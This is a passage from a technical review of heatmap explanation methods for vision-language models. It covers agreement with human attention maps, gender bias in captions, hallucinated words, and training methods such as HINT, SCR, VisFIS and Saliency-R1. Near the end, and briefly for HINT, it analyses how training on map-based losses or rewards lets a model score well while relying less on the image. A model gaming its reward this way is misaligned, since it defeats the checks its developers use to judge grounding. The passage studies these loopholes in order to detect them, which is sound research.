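| The map survives random weights | The method traces edges, or the picture has only one prominent object | Repeat with several objects and a second similarity measure |
| The map has a bright spot, but deleting it changes nothing | Rescaling hides a weak effect, the answer comes from the question, or other regions hold the same evidence | Compare the full image with a blank one, then delete all similar objects |
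| Deleting any region lowers the score | The masked image is too unusual | Delete less, and try another blank |
| Normalized scores jump around | The full and blank images give nearly the same score | Report the raw log-probabilities |
| Insertion is good, but deletion is poor | The map marks only one of several sufficient regions | Delete the regions together |
| Overlap is good, but deletion is poor | The map is plausible but unfaithful | Do not use it as evidence of grounding |
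| Deletion is good, but overlap is poor | The model relies on surroundings, or the mask exploits scattered pixels | Cover or replace whole objects |

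## What the maps show about visual grounding

If a model bases its answers on the image, its heatmaps should partly overlap with the regions people use to answer the same questions. Researchers have compared the two since 2016, and their results range from mild agreement to mild disagreement.

### Agreement with people

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected the human attention maps used in the comparison. They showed online workers a blurred photograph and a question, and the workers dragged the mouse over the parts they wanted to see, sharpening them with each stroke. Each map is brightest where the worker sharpened most.

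The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers did not know the answer and often stopped too soon, for example after finding two of the three players they had to count. In the second, workers saw the correct answer and sharpened as little of the picture as possible while still allowing someone else to answer. In the third, they also saw the sharp original. Other people then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures and were right 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% of the time for the three versions, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs. The maps from the second version therefore mark nearly everything people need to answer. But they record what a worker who knows the answer would show to someone else, which may differ from where the worker would look.

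The dataset covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Three people made maps for each validation question, and the average rank correlation between their maps was 0.623. The table lists this figure alongside the results for models that were not trained on human maps.

| Map | Model | Rank correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | – | 0.623 |
| Prediction of where people look when they have no question | – | 0.497 |
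| Fixed map, brightest in the center | – | 0.458 |
| The model's own attention weights | Co-attention model, 2016 | 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM | Model without attention, 2015 | 0.136 |
| Gradients for detected regions | Region-attention model | −0.09 |
| Gradients for detected regions | Captioning version of that model | 0.008 (with object outlines) |
| Optimized mask | LLaVA-1.5 | −0.201 |
| Optimized mask | LLaVA-OneVision | −0.195 |
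| Grad-CAM | Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 0.020 |
| GLIMPSE | Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 0.250 |

Many of these rows differ in data as well as method. Selvaraju and colleagues reported the 0.136 in 2016 for the same 1,374 questions that Das and colleagues used. For the two 2019 rows on detected regions, Selvaraju and colleagues ranked boxes instead of grid cells and explained the correct answer, even when the model had given a different one. Nobody had collected human attention maps for captions, so they compared the captioning model with outlines of the named objects. Shen used only open-ended questions with at least three human maps, and averaged those maps.

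The fixed map, a bright spot in the middle of the picture, agrees with the human maps better than any of the model maps do. Selvaraju and colleagues interpreted Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.136 as evidence that even a model without attention is "surprisingly good" at finding the relevant regions, but a model could reach that score by favoring central objects. Das and colleagues checked for this by removing every human map that correlated positively with the center. On the remaining questions, the correlation for a prediction of where people look without a question fell to −0.063, while the correlation for the co-attention model's weights was still 0.114. Those weights therefore contained a little information about the question that could not be explained by a preference for the center. The published figures for Grad-CAM and GLIMPSE do not include this check.

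Rank correlation is also a poor measure of whether a map highlights the right object, because it gives every cell equal weight. Das and colleagues used a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 cells. Suppose a heatmap has the same top 20 cells as a person's map, in the same order, but orders the other 176 at random. The correlation is then about 0.28 on average, hardly more than GLIMPSE's. If the heatmap orders those 176 cells in reverse, the correlation is −0.45, although it still highlights the region the person chose.

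Shen therefore adds a second measure, the average value of the standardized heatmap over the 5% of locations that people marked most strongly. GLIMPSE scores 1.01, meaning that its map is about one standard deviation above its own average at those locations. Raw attention scores 0.49 and Grad-CAM scores 0.27, although raw attention's rank correlation of 0.015 is slightly lower than Grad-CAM's.

The −0.09 is too close to zero, and the measure behind it too rough, to show that the model avoided the regions people chose. Selvaraju and colleagues scored each region by adding up the gradients for its features, without multiplying them by the features' values. This can make a region that supports the answer look like evidence against it. For example, if a region has two features with values 5 and 1 and gradients 0.2 and −0.6, the gradients add up to −0.4, but the products add up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.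 The scores are still somewhat informative, since they had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the effect of masking each region.

### The method can change the verdict

The last two rows of the table come from the same model and the same questions, so the difference of 0.23 between them is entirely due to the explanation method. Grad-CAM shows almost no agreement between Qwen2.5-VL and people, but GLIMPSE, which combines attention gradients across layers and words, shows about as much as the co-attention model's weights did.

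Xing and colleagues got their −0.20 by optimizing masks to find a small region that removes the answer when blurred. Their appendix gives nearly the same value for both models they tested, and an overlap of only about 0.01 between the masks and the human maps. They conclude that the models' focus can differ significantly from people's. Shen replies that these models are not inherently misaligned with people and that the masks were the wrong way to examine them, but concedes that GLIMPSE was run on a different model and perhaps on different questions.

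Shen is right that the −0.20 is weak evidence about the models, but so is the positive figure, because Shen chose GLIMPSE's settings for their agreement with people. The 0.020 may also underrate Grad-CAM, since Shen took the gradients at the final layer, where visual tokens have little or no influence left on the answer. The human maps' lead in Shen's deletion tests is better evidence, and suggests that the model depends largely on the regions people need.

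### Right answers and right regions

A correct answer and a plausible heatmap are separate achievements, which gives four combinations.

| | Map on the relevant region | Map elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model may have used the region, or guessed the answer from the question | The model used other valid evidence or a shortcut, or the map is wrong |
| **Wrong answer** | The model used the right place but misread it or reasoned badly | The model missed the object, or the map is wrong |

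Xing and colleagues found all four among LLaVA-1.5's answers to counting questions. They then sorted 100 random questions into the four cells by judging whether each map agreed with human intuition. All the models tended to give right answers with plausible maps on questions about the whole scene. They often failed on spatial and reasoning questions, even when the map highlighted the right region. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible maps than LLaVA-1.5 on most types of question, but not always better answers. Cambrian, which combines four image encoders, counted well even though its maps often looked wrong.

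The study used only 100 questions across five types, and the researchers judged plausibility by eye. The good result for whole-scene questions may also be partly because nearly any region is plausible when the whole picture is relevant. The failures on spatial questions are still useful, because if a model has the right region but gives the wrong answer, more training on where to look is unlikely to help.

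A map can help explain a wrong answer. In one example, LLaVA-OneVision incorrectly answers that a flower is yellow, and the map is bright on the pistil in the middle instead of the petals. The pistil is yellow, so the model probably gave the color of the wrong part.

### Answers that survive a blurred image

All four cells rest on the assumption that the image affected the answer. Xing and colleagues tested this with the same blurred-image comparison they use to select tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers whose probability fell by less than 30% when they blurred the image.

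| Model | CV-Bench | MMStar | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 25.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 13.6 | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| Cambrian | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

These benchmarks were chosen because their questions are supposed to require the image, but a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers on MMVP (about 76 of 300) hardly depended on anything that blurring removes.

The comparison between models is less certain because a model that writes longer answers can appear to rely more on the image. If each of ten tokens becomes 10% less likely, the whole answer becomes 65% less likely. Some of the answers that survived blurring may also have come from the patches of color it leaves.

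### Image encoders and language models

Xing and colleagues also tested which part of a model determines where its maps highlight an image. They compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision with language models of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and three sizes of Cambrian. The wording of the answers changed with size, but the maps looked much the same. Changing the image encoder while keeping the same language model changed the maps more. Models that cut the picture into high-resolution crops tended to produce maps that highlighted fine details, while models with several encoders produced broader maps.

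A significance test gave p = 0.0008 for the image encoder and p = 0.121 for the size of the language model. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. The result is strong evidence that the image encoder has an effect. The test didn't find an effect of language model size, but with so few models it could easily have missed a moderate one. The three Cambrian models also use language models from three different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

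The finding makes sense for these models, because the encoder determines what information each visual token contains before the language model receives the tokens. A larger language model cannot recover details that the encoder left out, even if it reasons better about the tokens.

### Gendered words in captions

Maps for single words have been most useful where a model repeats the same mistake. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied the words "man" and "woman" in captions. They fine-tuned *Show and Tell* on COCO photographs of men or women, with roughly three of men for each one of a woman. The resulting model used a male word for 34.1% of the women and a female word for 4.2% of the men.

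The researchers suspected that the model was choosing "man" or "woman" based on the surroundings. For 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, they computed a Grad-CAM map for whichever of the two words appeared in a human-written caption, and checked whether the map's brightest point lay on the person. They repeated the test with occlusion maps.

| Map | Brightest point on the person | Random point on the person |
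|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Occlusion map | 42.8% | 21.3% |

Both methods usually placed the strongest evidence for the word outside the person. Burns and colleagues found that, in these misses, the brightest point was more often on an umbrella, a bench or a suitcase for women, and on a truck, a couch or a pizza for men. The Grad-CAM grid has only 8 by 8 cells, so some of its misses must be due to small figures, but the occlusion maps used a slightly finer grid and gave much the same results.

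Covering the person is a more direct test. Burns and colleagues filled each person's outline with the picture's average color and generated new captions. The model still used male words more than 3.45 times as often as female ones, slightly above the ratio in its training data. The visible silhouette may have given the model some information about the person, but it produced gendered words without a visible face, hair or clothes.

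Their breakdown by object shows that the surroundings are only part of the explanation. For people with umbrellas, human captions used a female word 40% of the time and the model's captions 64%, as expected if the model associates umbrellas with women. In kitchens, human captions mentioned 0.95 women for every man, but the model's mentioned only 0.59. If the model also associates kitchens with women, a general preference for "man" must have outweighed that association. A map for "man" that is bright on the kitchen could therefore be misleading, because the kitchen may have raised the logits of both words. The difference between the two logits is a better target for the map, as it is for "yes" and "no".

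### Words for things that are not there

When a multimodal language model hallucinates an object or property, a map for the word may show whether the model mistook something else for it. In Shen's example of the dishes, the map for "noodles" is bright on a part of the picture that looks nothing like noodles. Shen correctly concludes that the image does not support the word, but the error has two possible causes. The model may have misread that part of the picture, or it may have written "noodles" because Asian dishes often contain them, in which case the bright spot is just noise. Covering the spot would show which happened, because "noodles" should become less likely only if the model had misread the spot.

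Another of Shen's examples shows how easy it is to read too much into a map. When asked which sex uses a restroom, the model answered that both do, although the picture shows urinals. The map is bright on the sinks, and Shen attributes the mistake to the model giving too little weight to the urinals. But the model's answer cites the urinals as a reason. The model evidently detected them and drew the wrong conclusion, an error that a heatmap can't correct.

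Misleading visual signals can cause hallucinations, though people often equate hallucination with a language prior. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tests models on whether an object has a certain property, using photographs labeled with 620 different attributes. For 10,791 questions whose correct answer was "no", it examines whether the language prior or the visual signal explains the wrong "yes" answers. It concludes that the language prior does not drive these errors overall, although the prior did predict errors about color, but not about material. If a model calls a plastic chair wooden because of its brown surface, the wrong word depends on the image, so a faithful map should be bright on the chair.

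This limits the use of heatmaps as hallucination detectors. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) tested one such use on the 1,000 most viewed paintings on WikiArt. Qwen2-VL-2B described each painting. The researchers then sorted 12,878 words and phrases from the descriptions by type, computed a TAM map for each, and measured how evenly each map spread over the picture, with 1 meaning perfectly even.

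| Type of phrase | Example | Evenness | Share of the map in its brightest 10% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named figure | "Madonna" | 0.949 | 31.2% |
| Visible object | "woman" | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| Artist, title or date | "Leonardo da Vinci" | 0.960 | 28.2% |
| Style | "loose brushwork" | 0.965 | 26.4% |
| Mood | "serene" | 0.968 | 25.9% |

The order is as expected, and it holds when the phrases have the same length. But the differences are small. Even the maps for visible objects are spread almost evenly, so a single map's evenness is a weak indicator of its phrase type.

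The model named the right artist about 82% of the time and the right title only 28% of the time. Neither the evenness nor the strength of a map separated right names from wrong ones. Fanelli and colleagues found only a weak signal, in the share of evidence that came from the image instead of the earlier text. This share averaged 0.93 for correct artists and 0.85 for wrong ones, and it ranks a correct name above a wrong one about 65% of the time, hardly better than the 60% that Sun and colleagues reached with older captioning models. The signal mostly disappeared when Fanelli and colleagues compared each name with the rest of the same description, so it reflects the whole description more than the name.

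Fanelli and colleagues suggest that the model can recognize artists from the image but tends to invent titles from language priors. They may be right, but the image can also influence a wrong title. The model labeled Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass* as *Olympia*, another Manet painting, so it had probably recognized the painter's style before it produced the title.

TAM maps are informative about what Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking depends on, even though TAM calculates them indirectly, from visual states that arguably can no longer affect the answer. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) blocked parts of the image inside this model and scored how well different maps predicted the effect on the text. TAM scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.40 for attention weights and 0.31 for random maps.

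The maps can also introduce hallucinations of their own by highlighting a region for an object that is not in the picture. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) traces this to the geometry of the space in which a model represents images and text. A patch of vegetables can score highly for "noodles" if the two words have similar directions in that space, even if the model never confused them. The same happens with "plate" and "fork" in TAM's raw maps. The paper addresses this with an orthogonal projection, which removes what one direction shares with another. A useful check before blaming a model for a strange map is to compute the map for a related word that the model did not write. If that map highlights the same patch, the patch may have nothing to do with the model's hallucination.

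### What one can infer from a map

Kang and colleagues measure how much a word depends on a region with the same kind of log-probability difference that Xing and colleagues use to select tokens, but they remove only that region. Suppose "yellow" has a probability of 0.90 with the full image. If it falls to 0.20 without the bananas, the difference is 1.50. If it falls only to 0.85, the difference is 0.06, so the word hardly depends on the bananas, even if they are bright on the map.

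Kang and colleagues remove a region by setting all attention to its visual tokens to zero, which avoids graying out part of the picture. However, the image encoder has already mixed information between patches by then. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) matched visual tokens with words in similar contexts and found that some tokens represent something elsewhere in the image. Blocking the banana tokens may therefore leave information about the bananas in neighboring tokens. Covering the pixels removes that information but creates an unnatural picture, so it makes sense to do both for an important conclusion.

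A heatmap that highlights an object makes it plausible that the model used the object, and a large effect from removing the object confirms this. But the model may still not have used the property in question. Suppose a model is asked "What color is the fruit?", recognizes bananas, and answers "yellow" because bananas usually are. The map is bright on the bananas, and covering them makes "yellow" less likely because the model can no longer identify the fruit, yet the model never used their color. Only changing the color would reveal this, since the model would still answer "yellow" for green bananas. Claiming that a word is grounded therefore requires changing the property it describes and checking that the word changes too.

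A heatmap that highlights something other than the object people sharpened does not show that the model guessed. Shen asked Qwen2.5-VL what type of court was in a photograph, and the model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. People had sharpened the player, while GLIMPSE's map highlights the orange surface and the lines. The surface is at least as good a reason for saying "clay" as the player is. In another photograph, the model correctly answered that people in a boat were rowing backward. People had sharpened the boat, while the map highlights the oars and the splash. Neither answer looks like a shortcut, although both maps highlight different regions from the ones people sharpened.

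These two cases are not conclusive either, because GLIMPSE combines the maps for all the words of an answer. The model explained its answer by mentioning the orange surface and the lines, so those words would make the surface bright on the map even if the model based "clay" on something else. Mapping "clay" alone, then recoloring the surface to look like grass, would show whether the model relied on the surface.

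An orange surface with court lines is good evidence of a clay court, but in the gendered captions, an umbrella is not a valid reason to call someone a woman. A map doesn't show which evidence is valid, so the reader has to decide. The reader can then change the surroundings without changing the object. If removing the umbrella changes the word, the model relied on something it should have ignored.

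A diffuse map is the hardest to interpret. It may be correct, as when a word such as "impressionist" describes the whole canvas. It may also mean that several regions each contain enough evidence, that someone averaged the maps of many unrelated words, or that the image hardly mattered and rescaling amplified small random values. Comparing the model's output for the full image with its output for a blank one shows whether the image had an effect. If it did, removing several regions together can reveal evidence that is spread out or repeated.

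## Training models to rely on the right regions

If a gradient map shows what a model relies on, training could penalize maps that differ from the regions people consider important. The map is differentiable, so a training loss can include it. In 2019 Selvaraju and colleagues used this idea in Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) and reported large gains in accuracy. Other researchers soon got the same gains by training on random regions, and researchers have since debated what the maps contribute.

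### How HINT works

HINT fine-tunes the region-attention model of Anderson and colleagues after its ordinary training. The importance of a detected region r is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score y over the region's features v:

αᵣ = Σₖ ∂y/∂vᵣₖ

The target is always the correct answer, because it is hard to define the right evidence for a wrong one.

A region's human importance comes from the attention maps that Das and colleagues collected. It is the average brightness of the map inside the box, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the importance is 0.8. The model's importances have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. For each pair that the model and people order differently, it adds the difference between the model's two importances:

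loss = Σ |αᵣ − αₛ| over misordered pairs + λ × answer loss

The answer loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. Suppose three regions matter for the question about the bananas.

| Region | Human importance | Model importance |
|---|---|---|
| bananas | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| crates | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| seller | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model ranks the bananas below the crates and below the seller, which adds 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks the crates above the seller, as people do, so that pair adds nothing and the first part of the loss is 0.6.

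Reducing this loss by gradient descent requires the derivative of each importance with respect to the model's weights. The importance is already a derivative, so this is a second-order gradient. In the simplified answering model from earlier, the gradient for an image feature was w_d q_d, and differentiating that with respect to the weight w_d gives q_d. PyTorch and similar software can compute second-order gradients for a whole network by backpropagating through the backward pass. The update also changes the weights of layers after the attention step.

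A model can lower the HINT loss by becoming less sensitive to every region, without ranking them correctly. Dividing all three importances by ten reduces the loss from 0.6 to 0.06 but leaves the order wrong. The answer loss limits this but doesn't prevent it, since a model that ignores the image gives worse answers.

### The gains on VQA-CP

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT mainly on VQA-CP (short for "changing priors"), a rearrangement of VQAv2 that penalizes guessing. Teney, Kafle and colleagues explain in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that VQA-CP's creators sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned whole groups at random to training or testing. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport" questions in training, the usual answer in the test may be "volleyball", so a model that learned the language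 prior will do badly.

HINT used human maps for 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the data. For comparison, the researchers applied the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | VQA-CP: all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
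| Attention weights matched to people | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

Matching the attention weights did not improve overall accuracy on VQA-CP. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the weights and the answer. The effect of masking each region had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 with the gradients. Training can therefore move the attention weights onto the bananas without changing how the model answers.

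Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, and accuracy on number questions fell slightly. That is odd for a method meant to improve grounding, because counting depends on finding the right objects.

For captions, the researchers used the outlines of objects in COCO in place of human attention maps, and applied the loss only at words that name those objects. Caption quality barely changed. The CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a split where the objects that appear together differ between training and testing, and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard split.

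The maps changed more. Their rank correlation with people's maps rose from near zero to 0.18 for answers and 0.17 for captions, on images the models had not seen in training. In a further study, 42 online workers compared maps from the ordinary and HINT captioners for the same human-written captions. They found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 33.1%. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT makes models more trustworthy. But HINT trains the maps to look right to people, so the workers' preference mostly confirms that the maps became more plausible.

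### Criticizing the wrong answers

HINT does not use the heatmap for wrong answers, so it can miss errors like one in Wu and Mooney's *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019). Asked "What is the man eating?", their model answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the man was eating a banana. HINT would have changed little because the map for "banana" was correctly on the banana, but the map for "hot dog" was there too.

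Their method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), adds two losses. One asks that some region in a set of likely important ones should matter more to the correct answer than any region outside the set. This is less strict than HINT, which tries to reproduce people's whole ranking. The other takes the region that matters most to the correct answer and looks at up to five wrong answers that the model currently ranks higher. For each wrong answer it adds

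w × (importance for the wrong answer − importance for the correct answer)

If the banana region has an importance of 0.6 for "hot dog" and 0.4 for "banana", the difference is 0.2. The factor w is small for answers with similar meanings, so the method hardly penalizes "cattle" when the correct answer is "cow". Without this factor, the loss is the region's importance for the difference between the two answers' scores. That difference is the best target for explaining why a model chose one answer over another.

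SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP when the important regions came from people's written explanations, 49.1% when they came from human attention maps, and 48.5% when software picked the objects named in the question or answer. The last method requires no human annotation of regions, which Wu and Mooney present as a practical advantage. In hindsight, the similar scores also hinted that the quality of the regions hardly mattered.

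### The same gains from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with deliberately bad regions. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so that the regions people needed least got the highest scores. In another they gave each region a random score, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

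| Regions used | HINT: test | HINT: training | SCR: test | SCR: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

The choice of regions made no detectable difference to test accuracy. The model trained with HINT on relevant regions and the one trained with HINT on fixed random regions were either both right or both wrong on 90.9% of questions. The figure was 83.6% for the relevant-region model and the ordinary model.

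Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses work as regularization, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set and less common in the test set, so anything that makes a model less likely to answer "no" will raise its score. In their runs, HINT raised yes/no accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% with relevant regions and to 66.9% with fixed random ones. On questions that were neither yes/no nor counting questions, accuracy went from 47.2% to 47.5% with relevant regions and to 46.9% with random ones.

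The loophole in HINT's loss may explain part of this. If the target order changes in every pass, the model cannot learn it and can reduce the loss only by making the regions' importances smaller or more alike.

To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a regularizer that uses no image regions. It penalizes the model in a way that pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, whether the model is right or wrong. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% on VQA-CP, with a training accuracy of 78.0%. This result strongly supports their explanation, because the penalty could not teach a model which regions to use.

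A grounded model should also do well when the answer frequencies do not change between training and testing. On VQAv2, HINT and SCR both scored 61.3%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The 2019 results had instead shown a small improvement. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because the original HINT run continued training on all questions, while theirs used only those with human maps.

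Such gains are easy to misread on VQA-CP. Teney and colleagues found that the answer frequencies in its training set are roughly the inverse of those in its test set, and that many researchers tuned their methods on the test set because the dataset has no separate validation set. Random answers drawn using the inverted training frequencies beat the best published methods on some types of question.

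Training with the human maps moved the model's importances closer to people's, but accuracy did not depend on this change. On VQA-CP, HINT raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.011 to 0.102 with relevant regions, but only to 0.051 with fixed random ones, and left it near zero with irrelevant ones. Even after training, for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three that people found most relevant.

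### VisFIS: a control that fails

The experiments with random regions show that two methods failed on one kind of test, which leaves open whether a better method could learn from human maps. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combine the ordinary answer loss with four further objectives:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should give the right answer when only the important regions remain.
- **Uncertainty:** it should give all answers about equal probability when only the unimportant regions remain.
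- **Invariance:** the gradients on unimportant regions should be close to zero.
- **Alignment:** the gradient map should resemble the human one.

The first two train the model on what it should answer when given altered inputs, without using a heatmap. In these inputs, a vector of minus ones replaces the features of each hidden region. The table gives the region-attention model's accuracy on tests with shifted answer frequencies. The synthetic scenes contain simple shapes with exact masks, and the questions in the GQA dataset come from detailed lists of the objects in each photograph.

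| Training | Synthetic scenes | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random importances | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

When trained with random importances instead of human ones, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, so its gains must have come from the human information. Accuracy also rose by one to three points on tests with unchanged answer frequencies, so the method did not simply trade accuracy on those tests for accuracy on the shifted ones. The VQA-HAT figures exclude yes/no and number questions, so the gains there cannot come from answering "no" less often. The researchers also chose their settings using data that resembled the training set, not the shifted test.

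It is much less clear that better maps caused the improvement. On the synthetic scenes, alignment alone raised accuracy to 41.61% and the rank correlation between the model's maps and the human maps from 0.29 to 0.37. The full method was more accurate, but its correlation was only 0.23, lower than after ordinary training.

Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility matters only when a map is also faithful. They sorted about 4 million predictions by the faithfulness of their maps, which they tested by keeping and removing each map's top regions. Among the most faithful maps, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the map was most like the human map, and about 12.5% of the time when it was least like it. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness. This fits the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg drew, but it does not show that training a map to look human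 makes the answer correct. The human maps mark evidence for the correct answer, so when a model answers wrongly, a faithful map will often point elsewhere.

In the same paper, such measures did not improve predictions of reliability. Across many models, accuracy on ordinary test questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted ones. Adding measures of how the models behaved when the researchers hid important or unimportant regions gave a correlation of 0.852.

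### When the relevant object is missing

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, raise a different objection to all of these experiments. The models receive a detector's description of the image, and the detector makes mistakes. If a question is about a cow that the detector missed or mislabeled, no training can teach the model to rely on the cow. In their GQA data, the detector correctly described every relevant object for only 30% of training questions and about 26% of shifted test questions.

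The usual way of choosing important regions makes this worse because it checks only whether a detected box overlaps the right place. It marked 5.4 regions per training question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match, so more than half of the regions it marked were wrong.

To measure the effect, Reich and Schultz described each region with word vectors for its name and attributes, which let them correct the descriptions and add missing objects in the training data. They left the test data unchanged but reported separate results for questions whose objects the detector had described correctly. The table shows how much each method raised accuracy on these questions in the shifted test, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained without it.

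| Method | Uncorrected training data | Corrected, regions chosen by place | Corrected, regions chosen by place and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| Attention matched to people | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |

All four methods helped once the training data contained what the model was supposed to use, and they helped more when the regions were more accurate. The effect of accuracy is evidence that the methods do more than regularize, although a comparison with random regions would have tested this more directly. Matching attention weights also beat HINT here, reversing the 2019 result. This weakens the case for using gradients rather than attention as a training target, even if gradients are better as explanations.

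Correcting the training data alone raised accuracy on these questions by 6.6 points, more than any of the four methods added. With LXMERT, a transformer, HINT lowered accuracy by about two points under the corrected conditions. On VQA-HAT, the corrections brought no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz point out that its image annotations cover only 80 kinds of object, and that it is harder to identify which objects its everyday questions depend on. The reply is therefore strong for questions about listed objects, but it leaves the original experiments on VQA-CP largely unrefuted.

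### A test that requires the image

A model can also pass the shifted tests without grounding its answers. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured whether each answer depended on the relevant objects. On the shifted GQA test, the region-attention model answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers were poorly grounded. On VQA-CP, poorly grounded correct answers also outnumbered well-grounded ones by more than two to one.

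They built a stricter test by changing the object and keeping the question. If the answer to a question was "cat", they edited the features of the cat's region to describe a dog, a bird or another animal, which changed the correct answer. The region-attention model answered 40.1% of the original questions correctly and 16.3% of the edited ones. After training with corrected object descriptions, its accuracy reached 64.4%, and only about 3% of all edited questions had a correct but poorly grounded answer.

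That improvement came from editing the input, without a loss that compared the model's heatmaps with human ones. The edits replace one word vector with another, though, which is much cleaner than replacing a cat with a dog in a photograph. The result shows that these models can learn to use the right object when its description is reliable, but leaves open how much the same training would help a model that works from pixels.

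### Rewarding the map in a multimodal language model

In Saliency-R1, from April 2026, Gong and colleagues brought the idea to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response earns a reward:

reward = correct answer (0 or 1) + correct format (0 or 1) + share of the map inside the box

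Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Because the map only supplies a number for the reward, training doesn't have to differentiate it, as HINT did, and so needs no second-order gradients. They compute the map by extending their fast method, which is based on direct contributions to the logits, to follow those contributions from the image through the written reasoning to the answer.

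The table shows results for the model with 7 billion parameters, in percent. The last column is the average over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Share of map in box | Brightest point in box | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3 | 24.5 | 65.1 |
| Plus imitation of written reasoning | 23.7 | 29.0 | 66.0 |
| Plus rewards for answer and format | 25.3 | 32.6 | 67.1 |
| Plus reward for the map | 30.1 | 38.6 | 68.6 |

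The last two rows give the fair comparison because both models had the same data. The map reward added almost five points to the share of the map inside the box and 1.5 points to the benchmark average. More than half of the benchmark gain came from SalBench, where models must find the odd one out in a display. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 0.8 points.

Gong and colleagues also trained a version with the map reward alone, which gave it no feedback on whether its answers were correct. It averaged 68.0, higher than the version with rewards for answer and format. They take this as evidence that models tend to answer correctly when they use the right region. They may be right, but the history of HINT suggests that part of the gain could come from the extra training and would appear with almost any boxes. Their ablations vary the reward terms and the kind of map, but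 not the boxes. Repeating the training with randomly placed boxes would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Good maps without reliance

Rewarding a map also creates an incentive to produce a good map while relying less on the image. The reward is the share of the image's contribution that comes from inside the box, so it does not measure how large that contribution is. Suppose the image adds 5 to the logit of "yellow", of which 3 comes from inside the box. The share is 60%. If the model instead guesses from the question, and the image adds only 0.2, of which 0.19 comes from inside the box, the share is 95% and the reward is higher. Multiplying the share by the drop in the answer's log-probability when the image is blurred would remove this incentive, but would require another forward pass.

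Training can also change the map by changing what the model writes. If the model mentions the boxed object more often and the surroundings less often, more of the combined map will fall inside the box, even if each word depends on the image as before. Gong and colleagues observe that the trained model's reasoning became shorter and more focused, so the change in wording probably explains some of the shift. Computing both models' maps for the same text would show how much of the shift it explains.

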